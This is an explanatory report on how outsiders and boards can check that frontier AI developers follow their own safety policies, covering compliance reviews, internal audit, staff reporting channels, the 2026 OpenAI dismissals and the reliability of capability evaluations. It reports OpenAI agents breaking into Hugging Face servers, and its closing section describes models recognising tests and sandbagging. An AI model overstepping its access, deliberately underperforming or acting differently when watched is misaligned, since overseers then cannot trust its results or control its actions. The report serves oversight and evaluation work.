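# Checking that an AI company follows its own safety policy: tested evaluations, independent validation and board oversight

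## What voluntary AI safety policies promise and what assurance adds

A frontier AI safety policy sets out how a developer of the most capable current AI models ("frontier" models) will test them for dangerous abilities, what protections it will add when it finds any, and who decides whether work goes ahead. The policies deal mainly with severe harms, such as biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

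A voluntary AI safety policy is a promise about work that outsiders cannot watch. Assurance is evidence, gathered by people who did not do the work, that the company is carrying out the policy as intended. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that outside reviews of this kind are common in financial services, nuclear power and aviation. AI developers have much less practice with them.

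Anthropic published the first safety policy in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined them later. As of December 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Homewood and colleagues had also counted twelve in May of that year. Six of the remaining signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no such policy, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*; IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for on-device AI. The policies began as voluntary, but California law now requires large developers to comply with theirs.

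### From threshold to decision

Most policies rest on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards, and a capability evaluation is a test of whether a model has reached it. How much the test can show depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full abilities, for instance by giving it tools, better instructions or extra training. A safeguard is a measure that limits misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of the model; some companies call it a "mitigation". Finally, somebody has to decide whether to train the model further, release it or stop.

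OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is an example of this chain. OpenAI uses two capability thresholds. High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*), while Critical capability could open new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, whereas a Critical model needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

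After expert assessments and several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. This is weaker than finding that Astra had reached it, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded the finding as preliminary. OpenAI nevertheless tightened its safeguards. It isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, increased monitoring, and strengthened protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy. It also paused Astra work that did not meet the new standard and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's cyber abilities before release.

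OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. These determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Because both steps are optional, OpenAI could skip them without breaking a commitment that anyone could hold it to.

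The twelve policies in METR's comparison don't all make the same commitments. All of them include safeguards for deployment, but only nine have capability thresholds, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven commit to eliciting a model's full abilities in testing. All twelve also address accountability, but METR's definition of this element requires only "intentions" to set up oversight, so meeting it is weak evidence of how much oversight exists.

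### Where the demand for assurance came from

Accountability was in the design from the start. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, published an outline of what a good policy should contain, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. It had five components:

- **Limits:** which observations about dangerous capabilities would show that further scaling is unsafe.
- **Protections:** which present measures are necessary to contain the risk.
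- **Evaluation:** how the developer will catch early warning signs.
- **Response:** whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and protections cannot catch up.
- **Accountability:** how the developer makes sure that it executes the commitments as intended, and how others can tell.

Under the last component, key stakeholders should be able to verify that the company is executing its commitments, "or notice if it isn't". Third parties should have opportunities for critique, and the company should not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way. METR expected voluntary commitments to fall short even with a good policy, and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

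In May 2024, eight months after adopting its safety policy, Anthropic published reflections on how the work was going and promised four kinds of "Assurance Mechanisms". The company would stress-test its evaluation process and have its safety and security measures validated, either publicly or by disinterested experts. It would also ensure that its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust had enough oversight to identify non-compliance, and it would update the policy through an appropriate process. The Trust is separate from the shareholders, elects some of the directors and has a role in overseeing the policy.

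The first of these already existed in part. An internal team had commented on whether the tests of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's newest model, might have failed to draw out everything it could do, and those comments had gone to the board. The fourth matters because a company that finds a commitment inconvenient can break it or rewrite it, and only breaking it counts as a breach. The first version of Anthropic's policy promised a pause if safeguards were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, and a rewrite in February 2026 made that promise conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds in it, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. There can be good reasons for such changes, but someone still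 has to be able to see when they happen, who approved them and what the old text was.

### Compliance and adequacy

A reader asked about the second mechanism. When Anthropic wrote that experts would see its measures "validated", did it mean that the measures would be sufficient if implemented well, or that the company had in fact implemented them well? An Anthropic employee answered that the natural reading was some combination of the two, and that it is very hard to validate that any security is "sufficient" against serious attackers.

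The two readings correspond to two kinds of review, and Homewood and colleagues keep them apart. A compliance review is a check of whether the company did what its policy says. An adequacy review is a check of whether the policy, even if followed, is enough to control the risk. Suppose a developer has built a model that could, with access to laboratory software, guide a person with little training through making a biological weapon. Two possible policies, each followed or ignored, give four outcomes:

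| | The company follows its policy | The company does not follow its policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong policy:** experts test the model with full tools before each release, and skilled attackers must first have failed to break its filters | The tests reveal the ability and the filters hold at release. The company passes both reviews. | Staff treat the release as a minor update and skip the tests. The policy is adequate; the company fails on compliance. |
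| **Weak policy:** the model answers a multiple-choice biology quiz before each release | Staff run the quiz, file the score and get every signature. The company passes on compliance; the policy is inadequate. | Staff skip the quiz as well. The company fails both reviews. |

In three of the four cases, the public is left with a dangerous model and no working protection. A company that follows an inadequate policy (the lower left cell) can get a clean compliance report as easily as one that follows an adequate policy (the upper left), so the report is not a verdict on safety. An adequacy review based only on the policy's text can't establish whether anyone in the company acts on it.

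Anthropic has since separated checking compliance from judging adequacy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a third party checks about once a year whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Different outside reviewers assess the substance by commenting on the company's risk reports, which are written arguments about how much risk a developer's models pose and why it decided to proceed. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to confirm internally and "show externally" that its safeguards are sufficient.

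The two reviews are hard to separate when a policy is loosely worded. If a company has promised to test "appropriately", a reviewer must decide what was appropriate before judging whether the company complied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' policies, found commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them or whether its planned responses would be adequate. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54 percent on the assessment's scale, three times the median of about 18 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller policies, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

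A company may have good reasons to make its safety commitments less specific. In its 2024 reflections, Anthropic explained that it had tried to specify in advance which test results would be intolerable because clear commitments are harder to relax under production pressure, though the thresholds may be crude. Later that year, it replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because predefined tests may miss new risks or set the bar in the wrong place. Both positions are reasonable, but the change makes assurance depend less on reviewing compliance and more on reviewing adequacy. An outsider with access to the records can establish whether staff ran a named test and what the score was. With an argument, the reviewer has to judge whether it is good enough, since confirming only that someone wrote it establishes very little.

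### Why a company's own report is weak evidence

Without assurance, outsiders must rely on the company's word. In August 2026 they had OpenAI's account of Astra's results, the safeguards the company had added and the work it had paused. That account may well have been accurate in every detail, but a developer reporting on itself chooses the test, runs it, grades it and benefits from a pass.

A developer that chooses, runs and grades its own safety tests can make errors at each step. It can choose a test that is easier to pass because it measures something related to the dangerous capability instead of the capability itself. Its staff decide when to stop trying to draw out the model's abilities, so a model that could have done better with another week of work gets the same low score as one that lacks the ability. Grading requires judgement when a result is close to the threshold. The developer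 also has an incentive to pass the model, since a fail can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed product while competitors go ahead.

None of this requires dishonesty. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Brundage lists mistaken claims and claims too vague to verify alongside fraudulent ones, and expects the risks from all three to grow as AI becomes more capable. Staff who check a safeguard they built and believe in are likely to overlook the same weakness they missed while building it.

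Self-reports still carry some weight, depending on what they contain. OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out Critical capability is more credible than a reported pass, because the result brought the company pauses and tighter controls. Outside evidence matters most when a company reports a pass, and Brundage describes three sources of it. Companies can publish facts that others can verify, such as a score on a public benchmark. Independent assessors can examine material too sensitive to publish. And where employees who report problems have real protection, the absence of reports is some evidence that nothing is wrong. The developers do not dispute that their claims need outside support. "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", Daniela Amodei wrote of her company's progress in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

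### Who relies on assurance

According to Homewood and colleagues, the people who carry out an AI company's safety policy know whether it is being followed, but nearly everyone else does not, including the company's own senior management and board.

Managers need to know of gaps while they can still close them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so they need to hear about any skipped or shortened test before they sign. The board needs to know whether management is following the policy, and because it is checking on the managers, it needs a source of information other than them. Staff on unrelated projects often see little of the safety work, but they need to know whether the company is keeping the promises it makes in their name. Homewood and colleagues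 suggest giving them a lightly redacted copy of a reviewer's report, which they would have to keep confidential.

Customers that build products on an AI company's model, or give it sensitive data, have a narrower interest in whether the policy's safeguards are running on the version they buy. Governments need to know both whether the company follows its policy and whether the policy is adequate, because a company can fully comply with a weak policy and still endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

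Rival developers are a less obvious audience for assurance. Some companies define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. Anthropic, for example, has promised to match its competitors' level of protection if it has "strong evidence" that all of them can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Such a promise cannot take effect until the competitors let somebody check their claims. The public has the least access and mostly has to rely on a reviewer's verdict, which is useful only if people can also find out who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw and what the company left out.

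## Checks inside the company: obligations, records, internal audit and staff reports

An AI company's own staff have access to its test logs, messages and meeting notes, and can check them before a release as well as after. But a safety policy is long and mixes firm promises with aims, explanations and hopes, so nobody can check it as a whole. Someone first has to break it into separate obligations and decide what would prove that the company met each one.

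On its policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) describes four shortfalls from its first year with the policy, which it found in a review in October 2024. Staff had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. A team had replaced the placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy, and the wording left it unclear whether that required a change to the policy. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin for further scaling mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case but concluded that it had to get better at tracking its own compliance.

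### A register of obligations

A register of obligations is a table with one row for each thing the company has promised to do. Each row lists the clause, what triggers it, the deadline, the person responsible and the evidence that would prove the work was done. Filling in the evidence column beforehand matters because a team that waits until a reviewer asks will offer whatever records happen to exist.

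The table below does this for four clauses from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and two from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has since begun to rewrite. Where the companies name no owner or evidence, the entries are suggestions.

| Obligation | Trigger | Deadline | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** publish a risk report | Publication of the previous report | Six months later at most; the report must describe the position no more than 30 days before publication | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve it | Both publication dates, and a list of models in use on the coverage date |
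| **Anthropic:** publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model | Anthropic determines that the model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public | 30 days after the determination | Responsible Scaling Officer | Dated determination, date of first internal use, publication date |
| **Anthropic:** share the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees | The report is final | None | Responsible Scaling Officer | Access list and log |
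| **Anthropic:** update the board on reports of possible non-compliance | End of the quarter | Every quarter | A named executive | Case log, compared with the board's papers |
| **OpenAI:** have sufficient safeguards for a model with High capability | OpenAI finds that the model has reached High | Before release | Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leadership decides | Finding, safeguards report and decision, all dated before the release |
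| **OpenAI:** have outsiders test a model's dangerous capabilities | OpenAI deems that the deployment warrants it | None | None | None possible |

Anyone can check the timing of Anthropic's risk reports. The 30-day rule for internal models is harder to check, because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that the rule applies to a model. If the company took four months to decide that a model was unusually risky and published 30 days later, it would still meet the deadline. The register can partly solve this problem if it also records when staff began using the model, who considered whether it met the rule's description, and when they did so. An auditor can then tell whether the company decided that the rule did not apply or never considered the question.

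Each row also needs the dates it was in force. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Before the July version, it promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff holding regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives everyone else with regular clearance a minimally redacted copy, because some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. A reviewer who checked a spring report against the July wording would be applying a promise that Anthropic had not yet made.

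With a register, Anthropic would have caught only some of its 2024 shortfalls. A date field would have shown at once that evaluations were late. The evidence entry for the sixfold margin would have stayed empty, so Anthropic would have seen early on that it had promised something it did not know how to measure. It would have noticed the weak elicitation only if somebody had listed the required techniques in advance.

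### Clauses that nobody can breach

One way to test each row is to try to describe facts under which the company would have broken the promise. OpenAI's clause on outside testing fails this test. The company commits to work with third parties only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. If OpenAI had never commissioned an outside test, it could have answered that no deployment had warranted one. In practice it has worked with outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, but the clause did not require it to.

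Anthropic's policy also has soft clauses. The company will "regularly" review its own implementation of the policy, will "usually" seek outside feedback on a draft risk report, and "may" tell the public about a serious confirmed breach. It also promises either to keep its safeguards as described in a risk report or to track and report noteworthy deviations. Weakening a safeguard therefore doesn't by itself break this promise, but weakening one in a noteworthy way and leaving it out of the next report does. The register's row for this promise should ask for a log of changes, so that a reviewer can check whether noteworthy deviations were reported, not just whether the safeguards stayed the same.

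OpenAI's clause could be rewritten along these lines, with an arbitrary figure for the length of the test:

> If a model has reached High capability in any risk area, or OpenAI cannot rule this out, at least one outside organisation will test the model in that area for ten working days or more before OpenAI releases it. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group will file the tester's report before the release decision. If no qualified organisation is available, the chair will record whom OpenAI asked, when, and what they answered, and will inform the board's safety committee before release.

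OpenAI could still release a model without an outside test under this wording, but it would have to leave a record, and a missing record would be a breach.

Fixed deadlines can make the work worse. Anthropic's three-month interval led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and the company said the evaluations that ran three days late were better for the delay. It later extended the interval to six months. This is more a reason to choose a suitable interval than to abandon deadlines. A company that needs discretion can keep it and record in writing who used it, when and why.

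### The three lines

A register is less reliable when the people whose work it tracks also keep it. Other industries deal with this by dividing the work of managing and checking risk among three groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, calls this the Three Lines Model. The teams that build and test a product are responsible for its risks and controls. A separate risk team challenges their work but still answers to management. Internal audit checks both groups and reports to the board.

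When a company tests, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the evaluation team runs the test and files the logs. A stress-testing team asks whether better prompts or more attempts would have raised the score. The internal auditor checks, without repeating the test, whether the stress-testing team saw the results early enough for its objections to make a difference, whether anyone answered those objections, and whether the version tested was the version released.

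Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is part of management. Under the company's current policy, the officer oversees the policy's implementation and the resources for it, approves decisions on training and release, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, proposes amendments, and receives reports of non-compliance. The officer also decides what the policy means where that requires judgement. Giving one person all these duties can help, because when several departments share a commitment, often none of them takes responsibility for it. But it also allows the same person to interpret a clause, approve a release under that interpretation, and then receive the complaint that the interpretation was wrong.

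Anthropic has placed some checks on the post. It asks staff to look for weaknesses in each draft risk report, and the chief executive and the officer must send that feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. Version 3.4 does not establish an internal audit unit. Anthropic promises the "regular" internal review but does not say who carries it out or whom they report to.

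According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), most outside assurance at AI developers concerns particular model capabilities, particular safeguards or security certificates. The paper finds little evidence that it covers organisational controls or compliance with the safety policy. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, however, must assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They may choose how to organise the work.

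### Designing an internal audit function

Gomez and colleagues consider which risks to audit, who should audit them, how often, and with what access. They rely mostly on professional standards and cases from other industries, because AI companies have little experience of their own to study.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. Model audits test whether the capability evaluations reflect what the model can do and whether its filters hold under attack. They examine the source of the danger directly, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. They also don't show the board whether a thief could copy the weights. System audits cover access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors have most of the skills needed, and the findings stay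 useful for longer. These audits can show whether staff would detect a successful attack on the filters, but not how often attacks succeed.

Governance audits look at who may approve a release, who can overrule them, and whether concerns reach the board. They are the cheapest and least disruptive kind of audit, since auditors work mainly from documents and interviews. But they can certify that procedures exist on paper without checking that staff follow them. Equifax, the American credit bureau, had documented risk registers and incident procedures when intruders broke in during 2017 through known flaws that it had not patched. A register of obligations could mislead a board in the same way. To check compliance with a safety policy, it is probably sensible to start with a governance audit in which the auditor picks several rows from the register and checks each one against the system logs.

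A company can assign internal audit to its own staff, who are more familiar with its systems, or to an outside firm, which has more distance from the work. In-house auditors can follow a problem until someone fixes it, and confidential information stays inside the company. But outsiders may still think the company is checking itself, and an auditor recruited from a safety team may end up checking controls they helped design unless the company imposes a waiting period. An outside firm can start quickly and brings tested methods. However, it requires the widest sharing of sensitive material, may be selling consultancy to the same company, and can find it hard to distinguish controls that work from those that are only documented.

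Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed model, in which a chief audit executive inside the company draws up the plan and calls in specialists. The drawbacks are extra coordination and the risk that nobody takes responsibility for a finding. Companies can also change the arrangement as they grow. Between 2018 and 2024, the British bank Monzo moved from fully outsourced audit to a mixed model and then to a largely in-house team. The mixed model limits what outsiders see, which protects secrets but weakens the evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed set of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying sensitive material. A company might also hire an outside firm for a separate compliance review, which serves a different purpose from a standing audit team.

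A company must decide how often to revise its audit plan and how often to audit each area. Internal audit standards call for a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. High-risk areas are typically audited every year, and low-risk ones every two or three years. Even a yearly audit is slow for an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days, or roughly three releases between yearly audits.

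More frequent audits take more time from the people whose work they examine, who at an AI company are often the same few safety staff who run the evaluations. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve half-yearly or quarterly audits for the riskiest areas and for use after serious incidents. An unscheduled review, for instance after a release without the required sign-off, can deliver a narrower opinion in six to eight weeks. Continuous auditing, in which software checks records as they come in, gives the quickest warning with the least interruption, but it is expensive to build and someone has to audit the software. A script could check the register every night for missed dates and missing signatures, while people assess whether the signed-off work was good.

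Under professional standards, internal auditors should have access to everything they need. Organisation charts and board minutes carry little security risk but show only what the company intends. Written procedures show how a control should work. To learn whether it does, auditors need incident records, walkthroughs and interviews. Gomez and colleagues recount that Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of daily practice found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

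Model weights, system logs and raw test results are the most sensitive material, and a leak could cause a catastrophe. Time limits, clean rooms and monitored sessions reduce that risk. OpenAI gave Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of the models o3 and o4-mini so that it could look for scheming. Where even restricted access is impossible, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not examine. Many compliance questions can be answered without the weights. To find out whether somebody skipped a test, for example, an auditor needs the test log and a frank conversation with the person who was supposed to run the test.

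### Reports from staff

Auditors check what the audit plan covers, but an employee may see a problem that nobody planned for, such as a manager cutting a test short the day before a launch. A reporting channel lets that employee give the company evidence to investigate.

Anthropic published its policy on reporting non-compliance and preventing retaliation in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) put its reservation in the title. The policy concerns breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a worry about a danger that the safety policy allows does not obviously belong in it. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* describe separate channels for emergencies and for general safety suggestions. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the reporting policy internally, adding more recipients and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach,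 and it posted the new text in March. Together with the commitments in version 3.4 of the safety policy, the process now runs as follows:

1. An employee who is unsure can make an informal inquiry. One who wants an investigation files a report, with or without a name.
2. The employee chooses who receives it. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.
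3. Anonymous reports go through an outside platform. One Anthropic employee has described how it works: the reporter writes up the concern, can attach documents, and gets a random password for logging in later to answer questions. The link works from a private device and after the person has left the company.
4. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct the problem if it confirms the report, and document both the report and its findings.
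5. The board receives an update every quarter on all such reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. A confirmed report that involves a material safety risk must go to the board promptly. Telling the public is optional.

Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

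The best feature of this design is that the quarterly update includes unsubstantiated reports. If the board heard only about confirmed breaches, an investigator could keep a case from it by closing the file. But the design has gaps. It uses the word "promptly" without setting a deadline in days. The rule that brings in a board member covers the Responsible Scaling Officer, but version 3.4 has no equivalent for the chief executive, who shares the final decision on every risk report and to whom other executives ordinarily answer.

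OpenAI's written arrangement is looser. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a suspected violation through the company's general Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports and to take proportionate action on those it confirms. The clause on these reports sets no timetable and does not mention the board.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, fills some of these gaps for both companies. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. At least every quarter, they must also share reports and responses with officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in a given report. Developers may not punish a covered employee for a protected disclosure.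 If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. A breach of the safety policy can qualify, because the Act obliges large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or to independent evaluators such as METR.

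### The dismissals at OpenAI

That last omission became important in early October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told the AFP news agency that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). Early reports, which simplified what happened, said they had passed confidential information to an outside safety organisation, and METR was soon mentioned.

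In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR conduct a limited inquiry and made Korbak its technical contact. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, to help read the logs. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful and exposed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation. According to Wall Street Journal reporting carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with an outside researcher to disappear. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

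OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it believes the researchers mishandled.

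The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post by Korbak. He says that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had done it. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni had been seeking an agreement among companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.

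Wang says her case had nothing to do with METR. OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says the company gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked, and that she reported having opened a sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

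Nobody outside the company can settle this disagreement on the public evidence, but documents could settle part of it. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter to the company's safety bodies, that the company was developing rules for the Hugging Face inquiry "in real time". An instruction dated before the conversations that named the approved channels, permitted contacts and forbidden subjects would support OpenAI. If there was no such instruction, the company dismissed people for breaking rules it had not yet set.

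The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company replied that it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, according to a staff memo that the Journal obtained. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi discusses the memo and points out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. He treats the quality of the eventual rules as an early test.

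Anthropic has drawn such a line for its own staff. Under its agreement with METR, Hindustan Times reports, employees should share information with the evaluators except in certain categories, including model architectures. Employees can at least follow this rule, but it also shows how hard the problem is, because the design of new models is what worried the OpenAI researchers. A company has strong commercial reasons to keep an architecture secret, even when that architecture would make a model harder to monitor. Under a rule like Anthropic's, an employee who sees that danger would have to report it to a manager, the board or a public authority rather than METR.

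Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. OpenAI disputes the reason for the dismissals, but the fear he describes depends on what employees believe the reason was. If he is right, a quarter with few reports through OpenAI's reporting channel is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, and directors would do well to compare the number of reports before and after October. Internal auditors would have the same difficulty, because they rely on interviews to learn where practice departs from the written procedure, and an employee who fears for her job can simply describe the procedure.

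## Testing whether the capability evaluations can be trusted

An internal auditor can confirm that a team ran an evaluation on time and filed the score, but it is harder to establish that the score reflects what the model can do. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the policy's stronger safeguards never take effect.

Evaluations can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Developers have a strong incentive to find such errors. An error that makes a model look safe causes the developer no immediate trouble, so it may go unnoticed unless someone is assigned to look for it. In its 2024 reflections, Anthropic accepted that it must either show that a dangerous capability was absent or act as if the model had it. Under that rule, a low score needs at least as much scrutiny as a high one.

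### How evaluations miss a capability

A model may fail a task because the testers gave it a poor prompt, too few tools or only one attempt, when a determined user would have got more out of it. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that nobody can guarantee that testing has elicited everything a model can do, and it saw no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit an ability and training the model to have it. But testers can show that extra effort had stopped raising the score by plotting the score against the number of attempts or the computing time per attempt. If the curve is still rising when the testing budget runs out, the score probably understates the model's ability.

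Refusals cause the same error. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 biology questions and answers 50 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 50 percent, but it correctly answered 83 percent of the questions it attempted, and someone who bypassed the refusals might get close to that rate. Testers can catch this only if they log refusals separately from wrong answers.

Anthropic had trouble with elicitation again in early 2026. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card (the technical report Anthropic published with it), the company under-elicited the model in a test of how well it could time harmful actions. This undermined Anthropic's confidence in the result, and the company had no other test to use. thezvi advised assuming that future models have this ability.

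A capable model can fail because the task itself is faulty, for example if a file is missing or the scoring program rejects a correct answer. Such faults often produce a pattern, such as every model stopping at the same step or a model that manages hard tasks failing an easy one. Faults can also raise scores. METR (2025) recounts that an early version of ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, overestimated what models could do, and that OpenAI had to rerun every model on a corrected version. A task without such faults can still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic warned in 2024 that question-and-answer tests are quick to run but may not reflect real-world risk. Trials that compare people using a model with people using a search engine reflect that risk better, but they take a long time and need good expert baselines and enough participants.

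Once a model solves the hardest tasks in a set, testers can't tell how much further its abilities go. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 because the model had solved some of METR's hardest problems. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that the company was relying on "vibes". In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure. A reader can suspect a ceiling when scores are near the maximum or when the upper estimate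 is many times the lower one.

Testers may also examine a different model from the one people end up using. A test halfway through training can miss what the model learns afterwards, and fine-tuning can add abilities to a model that has already passed. Anthropic's early practice was therefore to test again when the computing power used in training had grown fourfold, as well as every three months. Even testing the finished version is not enough for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. OpenAI's researchers call this a key flaw of ordinary evaluations in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), because attackers may retrain such a model to remove its refusals or make it better at causing harm.

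Testing a version without the usual refusals can help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of covert influence campaigns on a variant with reduced safety training. An auditor can check whether the tested version differs from the released one by comparing their identifiers and listing any training done in between. Safeguards may also differ between testing and release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

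A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. It might also score below its real ability, which they call sandbagging. Testers can look for remarks about the test in the model's written reasoning, changes in behaviour when they make a scenario more realistic, and a low score that doesn't fit with high scores on related tasks.

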